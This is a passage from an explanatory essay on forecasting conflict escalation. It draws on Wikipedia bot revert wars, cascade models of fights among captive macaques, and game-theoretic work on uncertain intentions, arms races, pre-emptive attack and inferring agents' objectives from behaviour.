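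Rising frequency is a worse guide to escalation. On English Wikipedia, reverts between bots in articles increased from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, and an observer at that point might have forecast further escalation. That year, a central database called Wikidata made the language links stored in each article redundant, and a bot called Addbot spent 20 days removing them with the approval of Wikipedia's editors. By 2016, with no such links left to remove, reverts between bots had fallen to 13,245.

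A real fight may not become more frequent. Mathbot kept adding long-form links to lists of mathematical topics, and FrescoBot shortened them whenever it ran, every month or two. This produced 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012, with no sign that either bot was escalating. A reaction-only forecast would have worked well for over two years but, as with the two booksellers, it could not have predicted when someone would notice the fight.

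The number of edits bots make doesn't separate fights from maintenance either. The busiest page Geiger and Halfaker describe had 54,946 reverts between bots, far more than any fight they found. It was a queue of requests for administrators to deal with suspected vandals. Some bots added requests, and others removed them once an administrator had made a decision. The dispute involving Mathbot that took the most human effort barely appears in the bots' edits. People argued for two months, and wrote 17,500 words on discussion pages, about whether Mathbot's lists could link to redirects.

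Damage is the most useful of the three criteria. An observer using it would have identified CyberBot II's deletions despite the misleading summaries, because comparing the versions would show that references were disappearing. But the observer needs a standard for what counts as damage. A bot that changes where a redirect points repairs it if the new target is the article's current title and damages it otherwise. This standard comes from the encyclopedia, so the observer can apply it without knowing either bot's objective. Similarly, the staff hosting the two companies' code repository may know that nobody should delete working code.

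The timing of other events can also help explain a revert. Xqbot corrected the redirect within five hours of a person renaming the article, whereas DarknessBot's edit came about seven months after Xqbot's. When one bot removes another's notice that a page is locked, it most often does so after 7 or 30 days, the two most common lengths of a lock. An observer who compared the reverts with the records of renamings and locks could have worked out from behaviour alone what the bots were responding to. Geiger and Halfaker knew which records to consult because they already understood the bots' work. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's purpose can still search for such triggers, but has to guess where to look and will miss any that aren't in the logs.

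## Fights in a monkey group, forecast without payoffs

Wikipedia's bots mostly undid each other's edits in pairs, but many conflicts draw in third parties. Pigtailed macaques often fight this way. One animal threatens another, a third intervenes, and an animal that has just been attacked may turn on a bystander. DeDeo, Krakauer and Flack (2010), in *Inductive Game Theory and the Dynamics of Animal Conflict*, looked for the rules behind such fights in a captive group.

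Game theory normally starts with payoffs, meaning what each player gains or loses from each outcome, and works out how the players should behave. Researchers rarely know the payoffs of a monkey fight. Inductive game theory, which DeDeo and colleagues introduced, instead estimates rules of behaviour from a record of conflicts and then simulates those rules to see what conflicts they would produce.

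### A record of who fought

Jessica Flack watched the group at the Yerkes primate centre in Georgia from June to October 1998. The group had 84 members, but the analysis covers only the 48 that were socially mature. She recorded 1,096 fights in 158 hours. A fight started when one animal threatened or attacked another, and ended once two minutes had passed without further aggression or withdrawal. The median number of participants was 3, the average was 3.7 and the largest fight had 36.

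The method uses only the names of the animals in each fight and doesn't distinguish between attackers, victims and animals that merely approached. Escalation here therefore means an increase in scope, with more animals joining, but larger fights were also rougher. The average member of the group received more biting, hitting and wrestling in fights of three than in fights of two, and more again in fights of four and in larger ones.

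The sizes alone were useless for forecasting. Large fights did not tend to follow large fights, or small ones small ones, so an observer who reduced each fight to a single score would have found no pattern. The names did contain one. To measure it, DeDeo and colleagues counted how often animal B appeared in the fight immediately after one that included animal A. Since B may simply fight a lot, they also shuffled the order of the fights many times, keeping each fight's participants together, and made the same count in the shuffled records. The strength of the link is

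ΔP(A → B) = (B's appearances right after A's − the shuffled average) / A's appearances

If A appears in 100 fights, and B appears in 30 of the fights that follow, compared with 20 in the shuffled records, then ΔP is 0.10. The same formula works for the link from a pair of animals to one animal, ΔP(AB → C), and from one animal to a pair, ΔP(A → BC).

There are 48 × 48 = 2,304 possible links from one animal to one animal. In the real record, 296 positive links were statistically significant, compared with an average of 212 in shuffled records. An excess that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. But the shuffled average suggests that about seven in ten of the 296 links could be accidental, so an observer could be confident that the fights were connected but couldn't trust any particular link. Links across two fights were too weak to detect.

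Even when two successive fights are really linked, the second may not be a reaction to the first. A delivery of food could start both fights among the same animals, much as two bots edited the same page because people had renamed articles. Captivity kept such outside events to a minimum, although fight sizes varied somewhat around feeding times.

### Turning links into rules

DeDeo and colleagues wrote each family of rules as C(n,m). The first number is how many animals from the last fight make up a single cue, and the second is how many animals respond to it together. They tested three families:

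- C(1,1): C joins the next fight because A was in the last one.
- C(2,1): C joins because A and B were both in the last one.
- C(1,2): B and C join together because A was in the last one.

The strength of each cue equals the corresponding ΔP. If ΔP(AB → C) is 0.5, then half the time, a fight that includes A and B gives C a cue to join the next fight. Negative values are cues to stay away, but these had little effect.

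A fight usually contains several cues, so the rule also has to combine them. Suppose A, B and D have just fought. The pair AB gives C a cue with probability 0.5, the pair AD gives one with probability 0.4, and the pair BD has no measurable link to C. Under the OR version, one cue is enough, so C joins with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Under the AND version, every pair with a link to C must give a cue, so C joins with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

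Each simulation started with two animals fighting. The program drew the cues from that fight, determined who would join the next one, and repeated this until fewer than two animals joined. This run of fights is called a cascade. When a cascade ended, the program started another with a new pair. The table shows the cascades' average size and length.

| Rule | AND: largest fight | AND: fights in cascade | OR: largest fight | OR: fights in cascade |
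|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(1,1) | 2.02 animals | 1.10 | 2.03 animals | 1.15 |
| C(2,1) | 2.89 animals | 2.12 | 5.59 animals | 3.73 |
| C(1,2) | 19.9 animals | 108 | about 40 animals | far more than 100 |

If the animals had reacted only to individuals, hardly any fight would have grown beyond two or three participants. DeDeo and colleagues describe three of the other versions as "forest fires" that engulf the group. That description fits both versions of C(1,2) better than C(2,1) with OR, which also produced far too many large fights, but whose largest fights averaged fewer than six animals. Only C(2,1) with AND came close to the real distribution of fight sizes. The comparison covers only fights of three or more animals, because every simulated cascade starts with a pair by design.

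The choice between AND and OR matters so much because the number of pairs in a fight rises faster than the number of animals. A fight of three contains 3 pairs and a fight of five contains 10. Suppose every pair gives an outsider a cue with probability 0.1. Under OR, the outsider's chance of joining is 27% after the fight of three and 65% after the fight of five, so larger fights are more likely to grow. Under AND, each additional pair with a link to the outsider adds a condition for joining, which slows growth. Two groups with identical links could therefore have very different conflicts if one follows AND and the other follows OR.

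Even the best rule produced slightly too few fights of ten or more animals. The fit is weakest for these large fights, which is a problem for forecasting escalation. DeDeo and colleagues suggest that coalitions may respond to other coalitions in such fights, but they did not simulate that rule.

### What one-to-one estimates can miss

If software agents react to combinations of other agents, someone monitoring the group can miss the cause of the largest conflicts by estimating only how strongly each agent reacts to each other agent individually.

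Suppose a log contains 1,000 conflicts. Agents A and B take part in 200 each, but only 20 of these include both. Agent C joins the next conflict 60% of the time after A and B appear together, and 5% of the time otherwise. C therefore appears in 6.1% of conflicts overall. After a conflict that includes A, C appears 10.5% of the time, a small increase because most of A's conflicts don't include B. The same is true for B, so each link has a ΔP of only 0.044. If the observer adds both links to C's overall rate, the forecast after a conflict with both A and B is about 15%, when the true rate is 60%.

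Adding up one-to-one reactions explained why three arming states can be unstable when every pair of them is stable, but it would not be enough here because C barely reacts to A or B alone. The observer has to count what happens after A and B appear together, and this log has only 20 such cases.

The number of links to estimate also grows quickly. For N agents, C(1,1) needs N² of them and C(2,1) needs N²(N − 1)/2.

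| Agents | Links from single agents | Links from pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 450 |
| 48 | 2,304 | 54,144 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 495,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 499,500,000 |

The macaque record had only 1,096 fights from which to estimate 54,144 links, so most of the links were very poorly measured. A rule with that many adjustable numbers can also fit noise. DeDeo and colleagues estimated, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that only about 2,000 of the links made a real difference. They also estimated that the rule about pairs remained clearly preferable to the rule about individuals after a standard statistical penalty for complexity.

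A simpler model may be enough. When DeDeo and colleagues rounded the strength of every link to one of five levels, from "strongly avoid" to "strongly join", the simulations reproduced the group nearly as well. *Capturing collective conflict dynamics with sparse social circuits* (Lee, Daniels and colleagues, 2014) replaced the pairs with about twelve subgroups whose members regularly fought together. This left several orders of magnitude fewer possible links and still fitted the data comparatively well. An operator with a hundred agents might similarly group them by owner or underlying model, though nobody can say in advance whether those are the groupings that matter.

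### Matching sizes is easier than predicting fights

The distribution of fight sizes shows how often a fight among ten monkeys should occur, but not whether the next fight will involve ten or which monkeys will be in it. The strengths of the links came from the same 1,096 fights as the distribution, so the comparison did not test a forecast of new data. But DeDeo and colleagues did not adjust the strengths to make the sizes match, so the match is still some evidence for the model.

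The simulations reproduced individual behaviour less well. Across the 48 animals, the correlation between simulated and real figures was 0.62 for how often an animal fought and 0.80 for the average size of its fights. Across pairs of animals, it was only 0.37 for the average size of the fights they both joined, so the simulations accounted for about 14% of the variation.

DeDeo and colleagues also shuffled the strengths at random among all the links, so that each animal reacted to the wrong pairs. Most of the correlations fell to around zero, but the distribution of fight sizes stayed closer to the real one than under the rules they had rejected. Lee and colleagues later confirmed that many different sets of strengths for C(2,1) give the same distribution. An observer could therefore forecast fight sizes fairly well while being wrong about nearly every reaction behind them. Such a forecast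 may be good enough for estimating how often large conflicts will occur, but it would not help someone decide which agent to restrain.

Testing a model on fights that were not used to build it is closer to real forecasting. Daniels, Krakauer and Flack ran this test on two descriptions of who fights together in *Sparse code of conflict in a primate society* (2012), which followed the 2010 study. According to UW–Madison's *Research shows how computation can predict group conflict* (2012), the description based on clusters of animals predicted the unseen fights better than the one based on pairs. The researchers estimated that an animal would need to remember at most about 1,000 bits to capture the regularities, fewer than the 1,128 needed to store one yes-or-no answer for each possible pair. The unseen fights came from the same group, so this test does not show whether the regularities hold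 in other groups.

One rule may not suit every animal. When DeDeo and colleagues sorted the animals by power, measured by the submission signals they received, C(2,1) with AND fitted the eight most powerful and the eight least powerful worst. The rule also uses only the previous fight, so it cannot produce a rhythm that lasts days. In *Evidence of strategic periodicities in collective conflict dynamics*, DeDeo, Krakauer and Flack (2011) found rhythms in the group's conflicts lasting from about an hour to several days, many of which they could not attribute to the environment.

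All of this evidence comes from one captive group. DeDeo and colleagues think members of more aggressive species, such as rhesus macaques, may need fewer cues to join a fight, but they had no comparable record of another species to test this on.

### Forecasting a fight that has already begun

The 2010 rules describe how one fight leads to another. Two later studies of the same group examined how a single fight spreads, and one found that one-to-one reactions can be enough after all.

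Daniels, Krakauer and Flack (2017), in *Control of finite critical behaviour in a small-scale social system*, used the order in which animals joined each fight. In one of their models, each animal that joins has some probability of bringing in each of the others, and pairs of animals have no added effect. With probabilities estimated from the record, this model reproduced the distribution of fight sizes. A second model, which matched how often each animal and each pair appeared but ignored the order, also reproduced it. This second result is weaker evidence because matching those frequencies guarantees the correct mean and variance of fight size. Together, the results show that pairwise estimates don't always miss large conflicts. Whether they do depends partly on whether the observer measures reactions within a conflict or between one conflict and the next.

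The model with ordered joining also gives a growth measure for the whole group, which is the average number of other animals that one active animal sets off in the next step. Fighting spreads if this number is above one. To calculate it, an observer puts the probabilities for all ordered pairs in a table and finds the table's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which activity multiplies at each step once the pattern of activity has settled. For two agents, this is the square root of the loop gain.

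The group was close to the point where small disturbances spread widely. When Daniels and colleagues forced randomly chosen animals to fight continuously in the simulation, three to five were enough to bring the group to its most sensitive state, or two or three if they chose the most influential animals. These tended to be among the weakest in the group, so someone looking for the source of large fights might easily have ignored them. Nobody has tested the simulated result by making real macaques fight.

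Lee, Daniels and colleagues (2017), in *Collective memory in primate conflict implied by temporal scaling collapse*, calculated how a fight between two animals was likely to develop as time passed. In the first few seconds, it would most probably stay between those two. Between about 4 and 15 seconds, at least one other animal was more likely than not to join. Once the fight had lasted 15 seconds, the most probable outcome was a fight of six or more. An observer can make this forecast with only a stopwatch and a head count, without knowing the animals' names, reactions or objectives. The forecast describes fights in which other monkeys were free to intervene, so it may not hold if someone changes how interventions work.

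The start of a fight was much less predictable than its course. Lee and colleagues found that the lengths of peaceful periods followed an exponential distribution, as they would if each pair of animals started fights independently of the others. In that case, the time since the last fight doesn't affect how likely another is to start. There were about seven fights an hour, so an observer could forecast how many to expect in an afternoon but not when the next would begin.

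The same study found that simple contagion, in which each newcomer adds about the same amount of time, cannot explain how long fights last. Duration grew with the number of pairs involved, not the number of animals. By the fitted formula, a fight among ten monkeys lasts about fifteen times as long as a fight among three. The length of the first clash also affected the length of later ones. A model of spreading that predicts fight sizes correctly can therefore still get durations wrong, so an observer should check both.

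### Taking away the peacekeepers

A male called Eocene fought more often than any other monkey in the group. Fights that included him averaged 5.6 participants, compared with 3.7 for all fights. Any animal that fights often will tend to be in large fights, but someone with only the list of participants might well have concluded that Eocene was a troublemaker and that removing him would calm the group.

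Eocene was one of three males that specialised in policing, which means intervening impartially in other animals' fights. Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005), in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, ran an experiment during the same months in 1998 to test what these males contributed. The researchers confined all three indoors for ten hours on a randomly chosen day once every two weeks. The males could still see and hear the rest of the group but had little physical contact with them.

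Fights were about as frequent without the males (7.3 an hour) as with them (7.1 an hour). But when the males were absent, the other animals intervened aggressively about 60% more often and joined someone else's attack roughly twice as often. They also bit more often and reconciled less often after fights. No similar changes followed when a low-ranking female left the group because of illness. Subordinate animals did not challenge their superiors more while the males were absent, so a struggle over vacant ranks is an unlikely explanation.

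A forecast based on who joined after whom would have given no reason to expect this. DeDeo and colleagues used a record from a stable period with the policing males in place, so the links they measured include the effects of whatever restraint those males imposed. Effective interventions occurred in fewer than 20% of fights. Flack and colleagues think the mere presence of the policing males changed how the others behaved, but a list of participants doesn't show when an animal stayed out of a fight because Eocene was nearby.

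Knowing Eocene's objective would have reversed the forecast for his removal. The observer could also have reversed it without knowing his objective, by using Flack's records of whether each intervention made a fight better or worse, which the 2010 analysis left out. But even a complete record of his interventions on ordinary days would not have shown how the others would behave without him, which Flack and colleagues learned by removing the males.

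## Games in which each side's intentions are unknown

DeDeo and colleagues did not use payoffs, but most of game theory needs them, so it is hard to apply when the players don't know each other's payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, explains why this problem seemed so hard. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's profits, on what it thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's profits, on what it thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes, and so on without end.

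Harsanyi replaced this regress with an imaginary lottery. Before the game starts, chance draws each player's type, which includes its payoffs, its resources and its beliefs about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but they all know the lottery's probabilities. A player can therefore work out how likely each type of opponent is and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. The lottery turns uncertainty about a rival's aims into uncertainty about a chance event, like the draw of a hidden card, which game theory could already handle.

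A player's type includes more than its objective. Two generals with the same war aims are different types if one has more ammunition, so an observer who learns a player's objective may still not know its type. The assumption that all players know the same lottery is strong. Harsanyi extends the theory to players whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other, which seems likely for agents trained by different companies.

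### Greedy or afraid

Suppose A faces B in a security dilemma. B is either greedy, meaning that it wants what A has, or fearful, meaning that it only wants to be safe. An observer starts by giving each type a probability of one half, which is called the prior, and assumes that the two types attack with these probabilities:

| Situation | Greedy B attacks | Fearful B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A has just attacked | 0.9 | 0.9 |
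| A has just held back | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that B is greedy after the observer has seen it act:

P(greedy, given the act) = P(act, if greedy) × P(greedy) / P(act)

The last term is the overall probability of the act, averaged over both types. If A attacks and B retaliates, the result is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.5. The observer learns nothing about B's type from this retaliation and would learn nothing from twenty more. After a long feud, the observer could estimate very accurately how often B retaliates and still not know whether B would stop if A did.

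If A holds back, the observer initially expects B to attack with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. If B does attack, the probability that B is greedy rises from 0.5 to 0.4/0.45, or about 0.89. If B also holds back, that probability falls to 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. The probability that B will attack the next time A holds back is then 72% if B attacked this time and 23% if it held back.

The prior still matters after a single act. An observer who began with a 10% probability that B was greedy would raise that probability only to 47% after the same attack. A second attack after restraint would raise it to 88%, compared with 98% for the observer who started at 50%.

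This calculation would give the same forecasts if the observer called the types 1 and 2 instead of "greedy" and "fearful". Someone making a reaction-only forecast can therefore use Harsanyi's method by treating the types as two possible reaction functions. The names become useful when the observer needs a number that isn't in the table, such as the probability that B will attack after a threat.

### Why the same threat calms one side and provokes another

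The political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways in which misjudging an opponent can lead to war. In the deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates how willing others are to fight, and their concessions encourage it to demand more. In the spiral model, each side wrongly sees the other as a menace and relies on threats, which confirm the other's fears. In *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis associates the deterrence model with the Second World War and the spiral model with the First, but says each fits only approximately.

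The deterrence model favours threats and the spiral model favours conciliation, according to a course handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. Jervis argues that the two models' supporters disagree more about what a particular state intends than about how threats work.

An example shows how both can be right. A greedy side could seize something worth 5 but would lose 10 if its opponent fought back. A fearful side would lose 10 if its opponent attacked, but it can prevent this by striking first and losing only 4. The same threat then raises the greedy side's estimate of the chance of resistance from 0.3 to 0.7 and the fearful side's estimate of the chance of attack from 0.2 to 0.5.

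| | Before the threat | After the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy side's expected gain from attacking | 5 − 3 = 2, so it attacks | 5 − 7 = −2, so it holds back |
| Fearful side's expected loss from waiting, compared with 4 for striking | 2, so it waits | 5, so it strikes |

The threat completely changes the behaviour of both greedy and fearful opponents, but in opposite directions. If an observer pooled records from many opponents, half of each type, the attack rate would be 50% both before and after threats. The observer would probably conclude that threats have no effect.

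A threat could restrain both sides if it raised the greedy side's estimated probability of resistance above 0.5 and kept the fearful side's estimated probability of an attack below 0.4. Similarly, when intentions are uncertain, Jervis recommends combining firmness with reassurance in a way that will not fail disastrously if the guess about intentions is wrong. He admits that neither governments nor scholars have fully worked out how to do this.

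Those who make threats often overlook that the other side may respond out of fear, because they know they mean no harm. When American troops advanced towards the Yalu River, on China's border with Korea, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene because it understood that the United States was not a threat. When China did intervene, American leaders took this as proof of unremitting hostility, since they assumed China had no reason for alarm.

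Knowing an opponent's true objective may not be enough to predict how it will respond. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout distinguishes aggressors that know they are aggressors from those that forget each act of aggression as soon as they commit it. An aggressor that knows it is one expects others to know too, so it takes concessions as a sign of weakness. One that considers itself the victim may respond to threats as a fearful state would, so conciliation may be safer.

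The psychologists Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin drew a related distinction in *Social Conflict* (1986). In their conflict-spiral model, each act responds to the last one and provokes the next, as with the multiplying agents. In their aggressor–defender model, one side pushes for a change and the other only reacts. They also described a structural-change model, in which the fighting alters the parties, for example by hardening attitudes or bringing militant leaders to power. Reaction strengths measured early in such a conflict would underestimate later ones.

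A record of rising hostility does not show which model applies. Tension between the United States and Japan grew throughout the 1930s, leading to the American oil embargo of 1941 and, four months later, Pearl Harbor. Jervis thinks this apparent spiral mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept that dominance. Historians disagree in the same way about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody wanted it and that France and Britain turned a minor dispute into a major one. Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America had been at stake from the start.

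Higonnet's and Blainey's accounts both fit the same sequence of acts, so which one is right may not matter for forecasting the next hostile act. They differ about what would have followed a concession. Higonnet's account implies that an early concession could have ended the crisis, while Blainey's implies that the loser would have had to give up a continent.

### Gestures that reveal a type

A fearful side would like to prove that it is not greedy, but saying so doesn't prove it, because a greedy side would say the same. If both types promise peace 90% of the time, an observer who starts with a 0.5 probability of greed will still be at 0.5 after hearing a promise. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has analysed how a state can reassure its rival with a gesture that involves a sacrifice. The sacrifice has to be large enough to put off most greedy states, but the gesture can't be so risky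 that fearful ones won't make it. A large cut in offensive weapons might meet both conditions, because a greedy state would give up its chance of conquest. If fearful states make such a cut 70% of the time and greedy ones 10%, seeing the cut lowers the observer's probability of greed from 0.5 to 0.125.

A forecaster who expects a gesture to calm a conflict assumes that the other side will notice it and interpret it sensibly, and Jervis gives reasons to doubt both. Cooperative acts are often undramatic and get little attention, as when Soviet troops left Finland after the Second World War. Governments also tend to see threatening motives in acts that a neutral observer would call partly cooperative. One of his examples is how John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, interpreted Soviet arms cuts in the mid-1950s.

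*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) models two states that decide in every period whether to build another unit of arms and then whether to attack. When one state is greedy and the other wants only security, the security seeker builds more on average, because it needs weapons to deter an attack, while the greedy state has no reason to pay for an army it won't be able to use. An observer who took the larger arsenal as a sign of greed would therefore tend to misidentify the greedy state.

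Fearon's model also shows how an arms race can stop without any change in objectives. Suppose that an attack succeeds only if the attacker has at least 1.1 times the defender's arms. Two identical states that are patient enough, and value conquest enough, each build one unit per period until they have 11. At that level, secretly building a twelfth unit would give one side only 1.09 times the other's arms, so both stop. An observer who had seen only the first ten periods, when the states matched each other exactly, might have forecast continued building. That forecast would soon have failed, because the states' strategies had included the stopping point from the start.

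### Why sides that would rather bargain still fight

War destroys things both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. Two of his answers are private information and commitment problems.

Suppose A and B are dividing territory worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 15. War is worth 45 to A and 25 to B, so both would prefer any settlement that gives A between 45 and 75. If both sides know this, A can demand 75, the most B will accept.

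Now suppose there is a 20% chance that B is resolute and doesn't mind losses from fighting. War is worth 40 to a resolute B, so it will concede no more than 60. A can demand 60 and be sure of peace, or demand 75, which an ordinary B accepts and a resolute B refuses. Demanding 75 has an expected value of 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 45 = 69, so A demands 75, and war breaks out 20% of the time. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is resolute, because an ordinary B would make the same announcement to get better terms. Before either side had done anything hostile, an observer who knew how much B minded losses could predict with near certainty whether war would break out, instead of forecasting a 20% chance.

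A commitment problem can lead to war even if everyone knows everyone's objectives. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.2 next year. B could then get 65 by fighting, so A could expect a settlement of no more than 35, whereas A gets 45 by fighting now. B would promise A 50 permanently to avoid a war this year, but B could break that promise once it was stronger. If A cares much more about what it holds in the long run than what it holds this year, it attacks. An observer who knows both sides' objectives still can't forecast this without knowing how the balance of power will change.

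### A simulated pre-emptive attack

Two sides may fight even if neither is greedy. Suppose both are fearful and, with the values used earlier, each strikes first if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40%. Each believes there is a 30% chance that the other is greedy and certain to attack. If each assumes that a fearful opponent will wait, the chance of an attack is 30% and both wait. But if each thinks that a fearful opponent has a 20% chance of striking first, the chance of an attack is 30% + (70% × 20%) = 44%, and both strike. This is called the Hobbesian trap.

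*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates pairs of civilisations in space that can't communicate. Each civilisation has a technology level between 0 and 1, which grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. This level determines how far the civilisation can see and strike. At each step, one civilisation, chosen at random, can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack destroys its target if the target is weaker and within range. Hiding makes a civilisation look less advanced to the other, whose observations are already noisy.

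A civilisation loses 1 point if it is destroyed. A "selfish" civilisation loses nothing by attacking, while a "weakly universalist" one loses 0.1 points, which represents moral reluctance. Neither kind gains anything from conquest or revenge, so the only benefit of attacking is removing a future threat.

The civilisations also differ in how they reason. A level-1 civilisation plans as if the other acted at random. A level-2 civilisation plans as if the other were at level 1, so it has to consider what the other wants and believes. In the main test, a weaker civilisation may be about to overtake a stronger one. Kuusela and Roy calculated the stronger one's best action for a range of beliefs about whether it is about to be overtaken.

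| Stronger civilisation | What it assumes about the weaker one | How often it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, level 1 | Acts at random | Always, if the weaker one might overtake it |
| Selfish, level 2 | Selfish | Always |
| Reluctant, level 1 | Acts at random | More often as overtaking becomes more likely |
| Reluctant, level 2 | Reluctant | Never |
| Reluctant, level 2 | Equally likely to be selfish or reluctant | Up to 23% of the time |

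The reluctant civilisation attacks at level 1 because a random opponent could destroy it by chance after overtaking it. At level 2, it realises that a reluctant opponent that had overtaken it would have no reason to attack, since that opponent would have nothing to fear from a weaker neighbour and would incur a penalty of 0.1 for attacking. This reasoning doesn't hold if the opponent may be selfish, because a selfish civilisation can attack without penalty.

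When neither side knew the other's intentions, nearly all the attacks occurred when the stronger civilisation was fairly sure that the other would overtake it. The results are split into four bands by its perceived probability of being overtaken. It attacked 14% to 23% of the time in the highest band, 3% to 6% in the next, and never in the two lowest. These rates are very uncertain, with margins of error of almost 25 percentage points either way. The weaker civilisation hid 31% to 50% of the time under this uncertainty about intentions, compared with at most 8% when each side knew that the other was reluctant.

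Kuusela and Roy's results don't show that higher-order reasoning makes the trap worse, although the paper's title suggests that it does. When intentions were known, moving from level 1 to level 2 eliminated the reluctant civilisation's attacks. They did not run level 1 with uncertain intentions, because a civilisation that expects random behaviour doesn't use the other's objective. Their evidence suggests that uncertainty about intentions brought the attacks back, but can't show whether deeper reasoning contributed.

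The stronger civilisation made its decision before either side had acted, so a forecaster would have had no reactions to study. Its strength and objective were the same in the last two rows of the table, and only its belief about the other's objective changed. A forecaster who knew that both civilisations were really reluctant would have predicted peace, and would sometimes have been wrong.

Longer simulations were easier to forecast from the record. With selfish civilisations, about a quarter of the steps were attacks, and the chance of an attack hardly depended on the previous step, so an observer could have measured that rate and used it to forecast. But when Kuusela and Roy varied the payoff for attacking, behaviour changed abruptly at zero. Attacks were rare when the payoff was negative and made up about half of all actions when it was even slightly positive. Records from games with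 a negative payoff would have given very poor forecasts for games with a positive one, and vice versa.

The simulation probably makes striking first too attractive, because attacks land at once and destroy the target completely. Kuusela and Roy cite an opposing argument by Janne Korhonen, who thinks uncertainty would deter attackers. The target might have grown stronger by the time the attack arrived, survivors might take revenge, and other civilisations might decide that the attacker was too dangerous to leave alone.

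### Can an observer infer objectives from behaviour?

If objectives matter, an observer might try to recover them from the log using inverse reinforcement learning. These methods infer a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high score.

Even a perfectly rational agent's behavior can fit more than one objective. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, keeps the agent's preferences in the same order, so it doesn't change what the agent should do. Observational equivalence, where different goals lead to the same behavior, is more serious. The repository agent may want a 30-second time limit, or it may want to keep the other company's agent out. An observer can tell such goals apart by watching a rational agent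 in enough different environments.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that more observation may not help to infer an agent's preferences if its rationality is also unknown. They treat an agent as a combination of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, including mistakes and biases. Even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, any reward function is consistent with that behaviour under some planner.

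An agent that always resets a time limit to 30 seconds may want that limit and be good at getting what it wants. It may instead dislike that limit most and reliably choose the option it likes least, or it may want nothing and follow a fixed rule. All three explanations predict the same edits, however long the agent is observed.

Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior may not reveal what it wants. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the agent's planner and its reward. Reversing both, so that the agent has the opposite reward but acts to minimize it, adds almost nothing to the program's length. An explanation in which the agent wants nothing and follows a fixed rule is among the simplest. They also argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated, because it has to describe the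 agent's particular biases. This last claim is an unproven conjecture, and the results assume a reasonable choice of programming language for measuring length.

People infer each other's intentions and often agree about them. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. One common assumption is that agents are roughly competent. It would have misled an observer of CyberBot II, the Wikipedia bot that deleted parts of references because of a bug, into inferring that deleting them was the bot's objective.

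The result also means that a forecaster who knows an agent's objective still needs to know how the agent pursues it. Any reward can lead to any behaviour under some planner, so knowing the reward alone doesn't rule out any behaviour. Hillenbrand and colleagues found a mild version of this when they told several language models to maximise profit and got quite different pricing rules.

Only some of this ambiguity matters for forecasting. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the same result, distinguishes theories that have agreed so far but may differ later from theories that can never differ. If two theories always make the same predictions, a forecaster can use either. A forecaster can therefore ignore whether an agent wants 30 seconds or perversely hates it, but not whether the agent wants 30 seconds or wants to keep its rival out.

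### When a reaction function is enough

Suppose A acts, B replies, A acts again and B replies again. Call the acts a₁, b₁, a₂ and b₂. The probability of this exact sequence is

P(a₁) × P(b₁, given a₁) × P(a₂, given a₁ and b₁) × P(b₂, given a₁, b₁ and a₂)

Every factor in the product comes from one of the two reaction functions, and no objective appears. An observer can extend the product to any number of exchanges and calculate the chance that the conflict grows, settles or stops. The forecast therefore doesn't need objectives if the reaction functions are complete and stable. They are complete if they cover every history and every set of outside conditions that could arise, and stable if the probabilities for a given history and conditions stay the same.

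No log is complete in this sense, so the observer needs a theory of why the agent acts as it does to fill in the gaps. The agent's objective is usually the most important part of that theory.

After the threat, the greedy side held back and the fearful side struck. Now suppose that the stakes rise because the prize becomes more valuable, or that capabilities change because each side gets a shield that halves any damage its opponent does to it.

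| Change after the threat | Greedy side | Fearful side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 − 7 = −2, holds back | Waiting costs 5 and striking 4, so it strikes |
| Prize rises from 5 to 8 | 8 − 7 = 1, attacks | No change, so it strikes |
| Shield halves damage | 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, attacks | Waiting costs 2.5 and striking 4, so it waits |

A forecast based on past reactions would be wrong about both sides once they had shields. An observer who knew their objectives and their estimates of the risks could predict both changes without having seen either side with a shield. A deadline can also change behavior by removing the threat of future retaliation, as the announced last round did for some language models in the prisoner's dilemma.

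The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about economic forecasting in 1976. Economists had used statistical relationships in past data, such as the tendency of unemployment to be lower when inflation was higher, to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that these relationships depended on choices people had made while expecting the old policies. If a government raised inflation to reduce unemployment, people would come to expect the inflation and change their behaviour, and the old relationship could stop holding.

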